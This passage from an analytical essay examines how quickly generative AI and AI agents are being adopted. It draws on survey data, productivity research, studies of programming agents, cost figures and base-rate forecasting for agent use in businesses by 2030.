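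However, the trend can't continue linearly. If the lag kept shrinking by 4.3 years per decade, a 47-year lag would reach zero in about 110 years and then become negative, which is impossible because countries can't adopt a technology before someone invents it.

Some of the shortening may also come from the date at which the data end. A dataset that stops in 2000 can't include a lag of more than 20 years for a technology invented in 1980. Comin and Hobijn reduce this problem by estimating the lag from the shape of each country's adoption curve. But a country that the technology hasn't reached has no curve, so the slowest adopters of recent technologies are the most likely to be missing.

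### Why factories gained little from their first electric motors

The account of electrification in Paul David's 1990 paper "The Dynamo and the Computer" helps explain why economic gains can take decades even in countries that adopt a technology early. New York and London had generating stations by 1881, according to History News Network. But by David's figures, electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories around 1900 and took about two more decades to reach half.

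In a steam-powered factory, one huge engine drove every machine at the same speed through shafts and belts. Owners stacked the machines on several floors to keep them close to the engine. Owners who replaced the engine with one large electric motor saved some money but kept the same belts, building and order of work.

The larger gains came from giving each machine its own motor. Machines could then stand on a single floor in the order that suited the work, and a worker could stop one without stopping the others. This layout often required a new building, and an owner whose old factory still worked well had good reason to wait until it wore out. Slow adoption therefore did not necessarily mean that owners had failed to understand electricity.

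David argued that computers might follow a similar path. American productivity growth did pick up in the mid-1990s, though it slowed again about ten years later. The comparison with AI is looser, since a company can install software without a new building. But the company may still have to change who checks the work, who is responsible for mistakes and what its employees do.

### The productivity J-curve

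Reorganisation also distorts the statistics that people use to judge whether a technology is working. Suppose a company has 100 employees who produce $10 million of services a year. If 10 of them stop their normal work for a year to redesign the company's procedures around a new system, output falls to $9 million. The company still has 100 employees, so its measured productivity falls by 10%.

If the new procedures are worth the $1 million of lost output, the company has produced as much as before. Statisticians would have counted a $1 million machine as an investment, but they mostly don't count better procedures. The next year, all 100 employees return to their normal jobs and produce $11 million. Measured productivity rises by 22%, which overstates the gain because statisticians count the return on the investment but didn't count the investment itself.

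In *The Productivity J-Curve*, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) named the effect after the shape of this dip and recovery. After they adjusted for uncounted investments related to computer hardware and software, US total factor productivity (output relative to the labour and capital used to produce it) was 15.9% higher at the end of 2017 than the official figure.

The correction to annual growth is much smaller. In a 2018 version of the paper, Brynjolfsson and colleagues put the gap at 11.3% at the end of 2004. It therefore widened by about 0.3 percentage points a year over the next 13 years. They found a small but growing effect from AI.

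The J-curve also makes it too easy to treat bad productivity figures as good news. A company that spends a year reorganising around a useless system will show the same initial dip, so it takes separate evidence to show that the new procedures are valuable. Brynjolfsson and colleagues rely partly on stock prices for that evidence, but investors can be wrong, as they were about eToys.

### Generative AI, the PC and the internet

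*The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2024) compares the spread of generative AI with that of the PC and the internet, counting years from each technology's first mass-market product. The counts start with the IBM PC in August 1981, the opening of the internet to commercial traffic in April 1995, and ChatGPT in November 2022. The paper's survey of Americans aged 18 to 64 copied the wording of government questions about computers that date from 1984.

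Generative AI reached nearly 40% of adults within two years, according to the St. Louis Fed's *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (2024). The internet took about five years to reach that level and the PC about twelve. The latest figures from Bick and colleagues, in *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall*, show that use rose from 44.6% in the third quarter of 2024 to 61.8% in the second quarter of 2026, three and a half years after ChatGPT's release. The internet took about seven years to reach 60%.

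Most of generative AI's lead over the internet in adoption comes from its first two years. Since August 2024 its use has grown by about 10 percentage points a year, only slightly faster than internet use, which grew by about 8 points a year as it rose from 20% to 60%.

These comparisons also depend on the launch dates chosen. Bick and colleagues, who based their dates partly on answers from ChatGPT, note that dating the PC from the Apple II and other computers of 1977 would make its adoption look even slower. Dating generative AI from June 2020, when OpenAI first offered GPT-3 to developers, would put 45% adoption in year 4 instead of year 2. Generative AI would then be only a little ahead of the internet, though still far ahead of the PC.

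The estimates also depend on the version of the data. The first report put use in August 2024 at 39.4%, but the current series puts it at 44.6%, so a reader who compares an old report with a new one could mistake the revision for half a year's growth. The working paper version of *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* described adoption at work as equal in speed to the PC's, while the published version describes it as faster.

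Even at 62%, the series provides little information about the ceiling. Logistic curves with ceilings of 75% and 100% can both pass through the first and last points, and they differ by at most about one percentage point in between. They predict 68% and 71% for mid-2027, a difference a survey could barely detect, but 73% and 84% for mid-2029.

### The head start from existing devices

Generative AI's early lead over the PC came almost entirely from use outside work. According to the working paper, 27% of workers used generative AI for their jobs in 2024, compared with 25% who used computers for their jobs in 1984. Outside work, the figures were 34% for generative AI and 5% for computers.

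Bick and colleagues suggest that cost is a likely reason. A household that wanted a PC in 1984 had to buy expensive equipment, and one that wanted the internet in 1996 had to buy a modem and pay for a subscription. ChatGPT was free and ran on devices people already had. By 2022, 96.8% of Americans aged 18 to 64 lived in a household with internet access. Netflix's streaming service had a similar advantage.

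The low cost also makes each new user weaker evidence of value. Someone who bought a PC probably expected to use it often, while someone who tries a free chatbot risks only a few minutes. Bick and colleagues point out that similar adoption rates at work don't imply that the two technologies are equally useful.

An AI agent that works in an ordinary browser gets much the same head start with individuals. An agent that needs a company's accounts and customer records gets less of a head start, because the company must first decide what the agent may see and do. Adopting it may be more like rearranging a factory than downloading an app.

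### Any use, daily use and hours

The rates above are headcounts, and the table shows how much smaller the numbers become under stricter definitions. The first row is from the series for all adults, the second is from *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*, and the rest are from The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*

| Measure in the United States | Second half of 2024 | Second quarter of 2026 |
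|---|---|---|
| Adults who use generative AI at all | 44.6% | 61.8% |
| Workers who use it for their job | 33.3% | 45.2% |
| Workers who used it for their job in the past week | 28.2% | 39.2% |
| Share of work hours in which people use it | 4.1% | 6.3% |
| Share of work hours it saves, by users' own estimates | 1.6% | 2.2% |

According to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?*, nearly 90% of generative AI users use it every week, but only a quarter use it every day. Daily users are therefore about 15% of adults. In late 2024, 23% of users used it daily, so the typical user doesn't seem to have become much more dependent on it since then.

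The share of work hours involving generative AI rose by about 54%, and the number of weekly users at work rose by about 39%. Most of the increase in hours therefore came from additional users rather than heavier use by each one.

These estimates of hours are rough. For example, a worker might work 40 hours over five days and use generative AI on several of the days, but not all, for between 15 minutes and an hour on each of those days. The total could be anywhere from half an hour (two days of 15 minutes) to four hours (four days of an hour), or 1.3% to 10% of the work week. From calculations like this, the published study could estimate only that workers used generative AI in between 1% and 7% of all work hours in late 2024.

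Saving hours doesn't necessarily increase output, either. Bick and colleagues note that workers whose employers don't know about the saved time may use it for extra rest, which is good for the workers but doesn't show up in productivity statistics.

Some evidence suggests that use of generative AI will deepen. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, found that in four out of five occupations, more than 20% of workers use it, but that no single task has an adoption rate above 70%. People who have used it for at least six months use it for more of their tasks, according to the Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026). This fits the idea that people learn to use it once and then apply that skill to other work. People with the most uses for it may also have started first. But Bick and colleagues found that workers whose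 jobs made them likely to use it were also more likely to use it outside work, which supports the learning explanation.

Forecasters should be careful about fitting a logistic S-curve to hours of use. *The Intensive Margin of Technology Adoption* notes that the logistic curve fits counts of users but not measures that include how intensively people use a technology, such as the number of telephone calls. A person can adopt the telephone only once but can keep making more calls.

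A change in a survey's wording can also look like diffusion. In November 2025 the US Census Bureau switched from asking whether a business used AI in "producing goods or services" to asking whether it used AI in "any of its business functions" (Federal Reserve, 2026). A company that used AI only to write job advertisements could answer no to the old question and yes to the new one without having changed anything.

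### Technologies missing from the data

Almost all of this evidence comes from technologies that succeeded. Comin and Mestieri describe their 25 as "major technologies". Even Comin and Hobijn's dataset of 104 technologies covers only those that someone thought worth counting in many countries. A comparison with the PC and the internet, two of the most successful inventions of the past century, can't show how often a technology starts fast and then stalls.

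The Bass model defines its population as the customers who will eventually adopt a product, as *The Bass Model* explains, so using it means assuming that the product will succeed. To apply it to the Picturephone, a forecaster would first have to assume how many people would want one, which AT&T got wrong.

A forecaster therefore has to estimate the chance of success separately. Suppose that, based on past successes, a new kind of AI agent would reach half of companies in ten years if it catches on. If only three in ten such products catch on and the others reach almost nobody, the average outcome is about 15% of companies. A supplier deciding how much to invest should use something close to that average. But a company planning for the agent's arrival should prepare for either about 50% or about zero, because adoption will rarely end up near 15%.

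## Measured use of AI agents in 2025 and 2026

Some forecasts about AI agents are old enough to check. In his January 2025 blog post *Reflections*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that 2025 might bring the first AI agents to "join the workforce" and "materially change the output of companies". No outcome could contradict a claim that something "may" happen, so the forecast is only worth checking if it means that both events were likely.

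The first part came true because companies regularly gave agents work that employees would otherwise have done. By the summer of 2025, 27% of respondents from large companies said their organisations had moved past pilots and were "scaling" agents, according to McKinsey's latest annual survey, *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026).

The second part of Altman's prediction requires a measurable change in what companies produce or earn, and there is little sign of one in 2025. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia for *Firm Data on AI*, and nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's employment or productivity over the previous three years. In McKinsey's 2026 survey, 37% of respondents credited AI with some of their organisation's operating profit, about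 the same share as a year earlier. Only 6% said that it accounted for at least 5% of profit and had produced significant value. Altman was therefore right that agents would arrive, but he expected them to affect most companies too soon.

Companies' forecasts about their own workforces did worse. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, 32% of respondents expected AI to reduce their organisation's headcount within a year, but only 14% reported in 2026 that it had. The pattern was the same among the 552 people who answered both surveys. Respondents also overestimated increases in headcount, which 13% expected and 8% reported. In 2026 the share expecting a reduction over the next year rose to 39%.

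### Businesses, workers and executives

The US Census Bureau surveys 200,000 businesses every two weeks from a panel of 1.2 million, so each business answers about every twelve weeks (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*). In September 2023, 3.7% of businesses had used AI in the previous two weeks to produce goods or services. By late 2025, the figure was about 10% (Tabarrok, 2026, *AI and Employment*). It then jumped to about 18% when the Bureau began asking about AI use in any business function.

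A quarter of businesses now use AI, according to Census figures in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Around 8 percentage points of the apparent 15-point rise over about a year came from new wording in the survey. In October 2026, 40.7% of businesses with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with 23.8% of those with 20 to 49.

Willison's updated chart shows AI use rising steadily in every company size group between February and October 2026. In September 2025, the investment firm Apollo had published a chart of the same data showing use falling among large companies. That decline could easily have been mistaken for the start of Gartner's trough of disillusionment.

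The Census question is about AI in general. Any business that uses agents also uses AI, so at most about a quarter of American businesses knowingly use agents in a typical two-week period.

Gallup surveys workers instead, and its tracking page on AI at work reports that in August 2026, 53% of American employees used AI in their jobs at least a few times a year, 32% at least a few times a week, and 16% daily. Kemp's *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes* gives figures of 50%, 28% and 13% for six months earlier, based on a survey of 23,717 employees. The share of daily users grew by nearly a quarter while the share of all users grew by 6%, so some existing users are probably using AI more often.

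Daily use also varies by industry. It was 44% in technology, 29% in finance and 24% in professional services, but between 8% and 17% in the other seven industries. Gallup doesn't ask about agents either, so many daily users may only be asking a chatbot to rewrite their emails. In Kemp (2026), *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*, frequent users mostly report spending less time on searching and writing.

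McKinsey asked about agents in its 2026 survey, which had 1,719 respondents in 97 countries. Among respondents from organisations with annual revenue of at least $1 billion, 40% reported scaling agents in at least one business function, up from 27%. The share stayed at about 22% for smaller organisations.

Even large companies usually use agents for only some kinds of work. Across organisations of all sizes, 12% of respondents reported scaling agents in IT, 11% in knowledge management, 10% in software engineering and 3% in manufacturing, according to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*.

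The accounting firm KPMG found a higher figure for the third quarter of 2026, when 62% of companies with revenue of at least $1 billion were "deploying or developing" agents (Blake, 2026, *AI Agents Enterprise Adoption Hits 62%, KPMG Survey*).

### Why the figures differ

| Survey | Who answered | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, August 2026 | US employees | Using AI at work daily | 16% |
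| Census, reported December 2026 | US businesses | Using AI in any function in the past two weeks | About 25% |
| McKinsey, May–June 2026 | People at large organisations | Scaling agents in at least one function | 40% |
| Gallup, August 2026 | US employees | Using AI at work a few times a year | 53% |
| KPMG, third quarter of 2026 | Large companies | Deploying or developing agents | 62% |
| Yotzov and colleagues, early 2026 | Senior executives in four countries | The firm actively using AI | 69% |
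| McKinsey, May–June 2026 | People at large organisations | Any use of agents, including experiments | 73% |

The two McKinsey rows come from the same respondents, and the 33-point gap between them consists of pilots and experiments. Including those also hides most of the past year's change, because the share of large organisations with any use of agents rose only from 70% to 73%, while the share scaling them rose by 13 points. Most of the growth in scaling therefore came from companies that had already been trying agents. KPMG's category includes companies that are still developing agents, although Blake calls all of them adopters in the headline.

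Measured use also depends on what counts as an agent. McKinsey defined agents as systems that can plan and carry out several steps of a workflow autonomously, but respondents still had to decide which of their products qualified. One manager might count a customer-service program that looks up an order and issues a refund as an agent, while another might consider it a chatbot.

Different people in the same company may also give different answers. Suppose an office manager who knows of no AI in the business fills in the Census form, while a salesperson drafts proposals with ChatGPT every day and the chief executive has just approved a trial of an agent. The Census would record the business as not using AI, Gallup would count the salesperson as a daily user, and a survey of executives might count the company as using AI.

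Many employees who use AI frequently probably worked for businesses that told the Census they didn't use it. About 32% of American employees worked for businesses that reported using AI in late 2025 and early 2026, according to The Culled Criterion's *Census Data Show AI Spreading Inside Firms Before It Shows in Layoffs*. In February 2026, 28% of employees told Gallup that they used AI at least a few times a week. If all of them worked for businesses that reported using AI, seven in eight employees at those businesses would have to be frequent users, which is much less likely.

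That 32% comes from the same Census data as the 18% above, but it weights each business by its number of employees. Suppose 90 firms have 10 workers each and 10 firms have 100 each, and that 16 of the small firms and 5 of the large ones use AI. Then 21% of firms use AI, but those firms employ 660 of the 1,900 workers, or 35%. If a quarter of the employees at those firms use AI, then 9% of all workers do. A supplier that sells to firms needs the share of firms that use AI, and an economist estimating the effect on output would do better with the share of workers who use it.

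### How long agents work alone

AI usage logs avoid some of these problems because nobody has to remember how often they used an agent or decide what to call it. In February 2026 Anthropic published *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, a study of its own customers. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, the agent typically worked for about 45 seconds after a user's instruction before stopping. The longest stretches, about one in a thousand, nearly doubled from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to more than 45 minutes in January 2026.

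These figures are nearly a year old, and agents have improved a lot since then, but they show how far use can lag behind capability. By early 2026 agents could complete some programming tasks that take a person hours, yet people mostly gave them short jobs and checked the result. Trust seemed to grow with experience. New users let Claude Code act without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%.

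Anthropic also found that software engineering made up about half of the actions that agents took through its programming interface. Its customers may not be typical, since the company is especially popular with programmers, and a company's study of its own product also serves to advertise it. Still, the result fits other evidence that programmers are the heaviest users of agents.

### A company that doubled its pull requests

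Programming tools record nearly everything programmers produce, so researchers can measure AI's effect on programming unusually well. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months. A pull request is a proposed set of code changes, which a colleague normally reviews before someone merges it into the product.

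The company took ten months to reach its target. The average developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. To estimate how much of this increase was due to AI, He and colleagues compared how each developer's output changed after they started using AI with how output changed over the same months for other developers at the company whose AI use stayed the same. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46. The rest of the increase occurred across all developers at once in early 2026, so it could have come from better models and automated reviewers, or from something unrelated to AI.

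The announcement itself had little effect. Developers' output rose by about 12% when they first used AI, then kept rising as they used it more. The heaviest users roughly tripled their output between the first and ninth months, while light users gained nothing, though this difference may be because productive developers found more uses for AI. Output rose by 44% in code repositories created since 2022 and by 12% in older ones, though the smaller increase could have been due to chance.

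The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so people don't seem to have responded to the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes declined slightly, so there was no obvious collapse in quality.

Human review did not keep pace. The company's pull requests rose to 3.1 times their earlier number, but the number of people reviewing them rose to only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%. The share that AI reviewed rose from 19% to 84%.

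The company was a nearly ideal place for AI to succeed, since it gave developers unlimited access to the tools and had plenty of new code. He and colleagues therefore treat their estimate as an upper bound. By the end, AI wrote about 90% of the company's pull requests. By contrast, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found traceable AI use in 17% of pull requests across 224 organisations. The true share must be higher, because developers can use AI without leaving a trace. Review was thinner at these organisations too. Human reviewers were writing about half as many comments per line of code as in early 2024, whether or not the code showed signs of AI use.

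### More code, but not much more software

Pull requests are an intermediate product. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, measured what happened further along, using public activity and Microsoft's usage records for more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. Developers who had adopted all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work on their own, increased their output by these multiples:

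| Output | Multiple of the level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Coding activity, measured by commits, rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to the human work that remains after the code is written, such as reviewing it and preparing a release. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI's output and human effort is 0.25, which means that more of one can't easily make up for a lack of the other.

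A simplified version of their model shows why. Let *C* be the amount of code and *H* the human effort available at the next stage, both starting at 1 and with equal weight. An elasticity of 0.25 then gives this output:

*Y* = (½*C*^(−3) + ½*H*^(−3))^(−1/3)

If *C* rises to 2.8 and *H* stays the same, output rises by only 24%, and even an infinite amount of code would raise it by only 26%. But if *H* also rises to 1.5, output rises by 80%. Once code is plentiful, a company gains much more from extra reviewing capacity than from a faster coding agent.

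Extrapolating from the automated step to the final product is therefore a mistake. A forecaster who correctly predicted the 180% rise in coding activity but assumed that releases would keep pace would have overestimated the growth in releases sixfold. However, the bottleneck can move. The company that He and colleagues studied eased its own by letting AI review code, and releases elsewhere may catch up if such reviews prove reliable.

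Getting people to use the software is harder still. Demirer and colleagues studied the Apple App Store, Google Play, the Chrome Web Store and SourceForge. More new applications appeared overall, but total use of new applications in their first three months did not rise on any of the four platforms. A larger share failed to reach even a modest audience, which may be because some are poor and others are hard to find.

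These results probably miss an important kind of software, the programs that organisations build for their own use. In McKinsey's survey, 32% of respondents said their organisation had decided against buying at least one software product or feature because it could build its own with coding agents. A program a hospital writes to schedule its own nurses never appears in an app store. It may save the hospital money without adding to any of the totals that Demirer and colleagues counted.

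### Costs

Agents can use a lot of computing power, and suppliers usually charge for it by the token, a piece of text roughly a word long or shorter. At the company with the doubling target, spending on Claude Code rose from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026. Over the same period, spending per pull request rose from less than $2 to about $19.

The total cost per completed task can still fall despite this, because developers' time costs much more than tokens. If a developer costs the company $15,000 a month, each pull request costs about $708 at 21.2 a month, and about $358 at 44.3 a month with the AI bill included. If AI accounts for only the 1.46-fold increase, the figure is about $512. The saving is large either way, unless the code that nobody read closely is expensive to repair.

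Other companies are finding the bills hard to predict. Blake reports that about 93% of the participants in KPMG's survey exceeded their AI budgets. In McKinsey's survey, 20% of respondents said operating costs had limited their organisation's use of AI, and the share ranged from 12% in consumer goods to 25% in technology. Prices per token have fallen, but according to McKinsey's Michael Chui, companies' token use has grown even faster.

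An overspent budget could mean that each task costs more than the supplier promised, or that employees found many more tasks worth doing. The second explanation seems at least partly true, because 60% of McKinsey's respondents expected their organisations to increase their investment in AI over the next year.

### Trust

The technology website VentureBeat surveys companies about whether they let agents change live systems without human approval. In July 2026, 75% of respondents whose organisations used autonomous agents said they already allowed some of these changes or were building systems to allow them within a year. In August the figure was 56% (Plumb, 2026, *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*).

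The August survey had 140 respondents, about 118 of them at organisations that used agents. A random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 9 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain a 19-point drop. But the respondents were volunteers from VentureBeat's readers and panel members, and a different group answered each month. August's group had more people with the final say over AI purchases than July's, 53% compared with 44%. In July these buyers had been more willing than other respondents to allow unreviewed changes, so having more of them should have raised the August figure. Among these buyers, the share fell from 88% to 61%.

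The decline is also harder to believe because the share of respondents using OpenAI's tools for testing agents rose from 31% to 59% in the same month. Companies don't usually change their software and safety policies that quickly, so the two groups of respondents probably differed in ways that VentureBeat didn't measure.

The August levels are more useful than the change. Among organisations with autonomous agents, 32% already let some low-risk agents make changes without review, 24% were working towards it, and 42% expected to keep human approval for the foreseeable future. Their caution is reasonable, because 61% of organisations that test their AI before release had seen at least one agent or AI feature pass its tests and then cause a failure that affected customers within the past year. The 61% doesn't measure how often agents fail, because a company with hundreds of agents counts after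 a single failure.

### Abandonment

Unlike Gill's study of expert systems, none of these surveys follows individual agents over time. The rise in scaling at large companies is encouraging, but it is a net figure. Like a supplier's total of systems in use, it can rise even while some companies abandon their agents. Gartner expects companies to cancel more than 40% of agent projects by the end of 2027, a forecast nobody can check yet.

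Even good data on abandonment would be easy to misread. The company in He and colleagues' study retired Cursor, one of its two main AI coding tools, in February 2026, after most developers had moved to Claude Code. In a survey of products, this would count as a failure, even though the developers were using AI more than ever. However, about a fifth of the developers in the main analysis never adopted either tool, despite free access and a public target.

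### The six signs by sector

The table applies the six signs of traction from earlier technologies to agents as of late 2026. Most of the answers outside software development rest on surveys about AI in general.

| Sign | Software development | Customer service and other service operations | Finance and professional services | Manufacturing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One adopter gains alone | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
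| Operating budgets pay | Mostly yes | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Use continues after the pilot | Yes, so far | Unclear | Unclear | Few have got past a pilot |
| Upkeep stays affordable | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Fits existing systems | Yes, especially newer code | Partly | Partly | Mostly no |
| Cost per completed task falls | Probably | For some users | Unclear | For some users |

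Current AI agents do best on the first sign, which the Semantic Web and the software agents of the 1990s mostly failed. A company can give an agent its own documents and code without waiting for anyone else to change theirs.

Software development also does well on most of the others. Programmers already had systems for storing every version of their code, testing it automatically and undoing mistakes, so an agent could join a process designed to catch errors. Few other jobs have anything similar. For example, if an agent sends a customer the wrong refund, the company can't undo the mistake just by restoring an earlier version of a file.

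There is some evidence that AI saves money in service operations and manufacturing. Among McKinsey's respondents whose organisations used AI in these functions, nearly four in ten reported that it had reduced costs there, slightly more than in software engineering. But the question covered all AI, including older systems that forecast demand or inspect parts. Many people in finance and professional services use AI daily, but daily use of a chatbot is weak evidence of whether a bank will let an agent change its records.

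Upkeep is the least certain sign in every sector. The cost of maintaining expert systems became clear only after companies had run them for several years, and most agent-written code is less than two years old. Maintenance may be cheap if developers can ask an agent to explain and repair code that no person has read carefully. Otherwise, the low rate of reversed changes in He and colleagues' study will have been misleading.

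Software companies might also be unusual customers, as DEC was with XCON, whose success with AI agents is a poor guide to everyone else's. *How small businesses are really using AI around the country* (Scribner, 2026) reports a survey of 2,474 small-business owners who had completed a Goldman Sachs training programme, in which 64% used AI to write marketing material but only 15% used it for coding. The comparison with DEC has limits, since DEC needed a team of specialists to write XCON's rules, while a small business can try a general-purpose agent right away. But the owner still has to find work that the agent can do reliably and someone who can tell when it has failed.

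## Base rates for the adoption of AI agents

AI agents have caught on fastest among programmers, so the most useful forecast now is about other kinds of work. A survey could settle this one:

> In a random-sample survey covering October to December 2030, will at least 50% of American businesses with 250 or more employees report having used AI agents outside software development and IT every week for the past twelve months?

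An agent counts if it completes multi-step tasks and changes something in the company's live systems, such as an order or a customer's record, without a person approving each step. This excludes chatbots that only draft text, and the twelve-month requirement excludes pilots. Nobody has measured adoption by this exact definition. McKinsey found that 40% of large organisations are scaling agents, but that figure includes agents for IT and software development, so the share that meets this definition is probably much lower.

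### What each base rate measures

| Rate | What it counts | What it would predict about agents |
|---|---|---|
| About a third | Early expert systems still thriving after five years, in Gill's survey | Whether an agent that a company has installed will last |
| About 40% | Technologies that recovered from a trough, by The Economist's estimate | Whether agents would come back if they went out of fashion |
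| 14% to 39% | Dated forecasts that came true close to the predicted year, according to Fye and colleagues | Whether something will happen about when a forecaster said it would |

For horizons of up to ten years, Fye's figure is 38–39%, close to the other two rates. The three rates describe different things, so their agreement is a coincidence and does not confirm their average of about 37%.

Gill counted systems, but the question is about businesses. Suppose a business installs five agents and each has a one-third chance of lasting five years. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one lasts is 1 − (2/3)⁵, or 87%, so most agents could fail while most businesses kept at least one. The Economist's estimate applies only to technologies that have already fallen into a trough, and agents haven't clearly fallen into one. Fye and colleagues counted early arrivals as errors. A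 forecast made now about late 2030 has a horizon of four years, so their rule allows 1.2 years either way. If agents passed the 50% mark in 2028 and stayed above it, the forecast would be a miss under that rule, even though the answer to the question would be yes.

Multiplying the rates is no better. The result, about 5%, is low only because each extra factor makes it smaller. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders faced this problem when they estimated the chance that AI would be able to do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less by 2043. They multiplied ten probabilities, ranging from 16% to 95%, and got 0.4%. They admitted that this method is "almost fated to produce low odds". It can still be valid if each probability is conditional on the earlier steps succeeding and no step can be bypassed, but the three historical rates meet neither condition.

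### Updating on current use

Bayes' rule, the standard way to revise a probability in light of evidence, is easiest to apply to odds. A probability of one third is the same as odds of 1 to 2. The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the answer will be yes, divided by the probability of seeing it if the answer will be no.

*new odds* = *old odds* × *likelihood ratio*

A starting probability of one third is odds of 1 to 2. If the evidence is twice as likely under success as under failure, the odds become 1 to 1, or 50%. If it is four times as likely, they become 2 to 1, or 67%, and if it is eight times as likely, 4 to 1, or 80%. These numbers are only illustrative. Nobody knows how often technologies like agents pass a threshold like this one, so one third is just a convenient starting point. The table shows how much the starting point matters.

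| Starting probability | Ratio of ½ | Ratio of 2 | Ratio of 4 | Ratio of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 7 | 8% | 25% | 40% | 57% |
| 1 in 3 | 20% | 50% | 67% | 80% |
| 2 in 5 | 25% | 57% | 73% | 84% |

Current use is the obvious evidence for adjusting the base rate. The share of large organisations in McKinsey's sample that were scaling agents rose from 27% to 40% in a year. If eight in ten technologies that eventually pass the threshold would show growth like this at the same stage, and four in ten that stall would too, the likelihood ratio is 8 ÷ 4 = 2.

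The four is a guess, but it shouldn't be close to zero, because many products grow quickly for a while. Sales of expert systems doubled every year before the systems disappointed investors. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, point out that the mobile game Pokémon Go and the social network Threads initially grew at least as fast as ChatGPT.

A ratio of 4 would require evidence that only two of the ten stalled technologies could produce, and a ratio of 8 would require evidence that only one could. A study might qualify for a ratio of 4 if it followed agents installed in customer service and finance in 2025 and found most of them still working two years later. No such study exists, so a ratio of about 2 seems reasonable for now, which would put the example at 50%.

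Counting the same evidence repeatedly can easily raise an estimate to 80%. McKinsey, Gallup and the Census Bureau all found AI use rising, but they mostly detected the same trend, so the second and third findings add little to the first. Giving each a likelihood ratio of 2 and multiplying them to get 8 would overstate the evidence. Bad news can be overweighted too. Many companies have seen an agent pass its tests and then fail with customers, but that would probably also happen with a young technology that was going to succeed, so its likelihood ratio is only slightly below 1.

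### How little a handful of cases settles

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out how to estimate a success rate from very few cases. If *s* of *n* past cases succeeded, his rule puts the chance that the next one will succeed at:

(*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2)

The rule assumes that every success rate from 0% to 100% is equally likely before anyone looks at the cases. This has the same effect as adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record.

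The estimated chance that a technology vision will arrive as described and on time depends heavily on which past cases are counted. Expert systems, the Semantic Web, the software agents of the 1990s, self-driving cars and AI in radiology all failed to do so. From these five cases, Laplace's rule of succession gives the next vision a 1/7 chance of success, or 14%. Adding the web and the smartphone as successes raises it to 3/9, or 33%, and adding email and online banking as well raises it to 5/11, or 45%.

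Seven cases would be too few even if someone had drawn them at random. Under Laplace's starting assumption, two successes in seven cases imply a 95% chance that the true rate is between 9% and 65%. With 33 successes in 100 cases, the estimate would still be 33%, but the range would shrink to about 25% to 43%. A larger sample of famous cases would still be biased, however.

### Choosing a reference class

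In the 1970s the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky recommended that forecasters start from the results of similar past cases and then adjust for what is special about the new one. Kahneman later called this the outside view, in contrast to the inside view, which is a forecast built from the details of one's own plan.

Kahneman had learned the difference while helping write a school textbook in Israel. The group expected to finish in about two years. A curriculum expert in the group then recalled that about 40% of similar groups had never finished and that the others had taken at least seven years. Until then, he hadn't thought to apply this to his own group. The book took another eight years, and the education ministry never used it.

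The outside view suits textbook projects because they are much alike. It is harder to decide what to compare an AI agent with. The logician John Venn pointed out in the nineteenth century that anything belongs to many classes at once, and the frequency of an outcome can differ in each. An agent is a piece of business software, a use of a general-purpose technology and a second attempt at the software agents of the 1990s, and each of these classes can have a different base rate of adoption.

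The choice of which past technology to use as a base rate can decide the answer. Suppose a tenth of the businesses in the question meet its definition of adoption today. If agents spread as fast as hybrid corn did in Iowa, they would reach half of the businesses in about two years, well before the deadline. If they spread as slowly as electric motors did in American factories, on a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100%, they would reach half around 2041.

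Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, complained in a 2021 post that people had begun to call almost any analogy or trend an "outside view". The label gave those arguments credibility that only the narrower method deserved. His warning applies to the example above, since corn and motors are two analogies rather than a sample.

*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 essay, makes the more basic objection that the failure of many past predictions of a radical break isn't enough to dismiss a new one. If it were, nothing could ever be a bigger change than those before it. This is a sound objection to an outside view that rules out a break, but an outside view can also give a break a low probability and raise it as evidence arrives.

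### Three views of whether history applies

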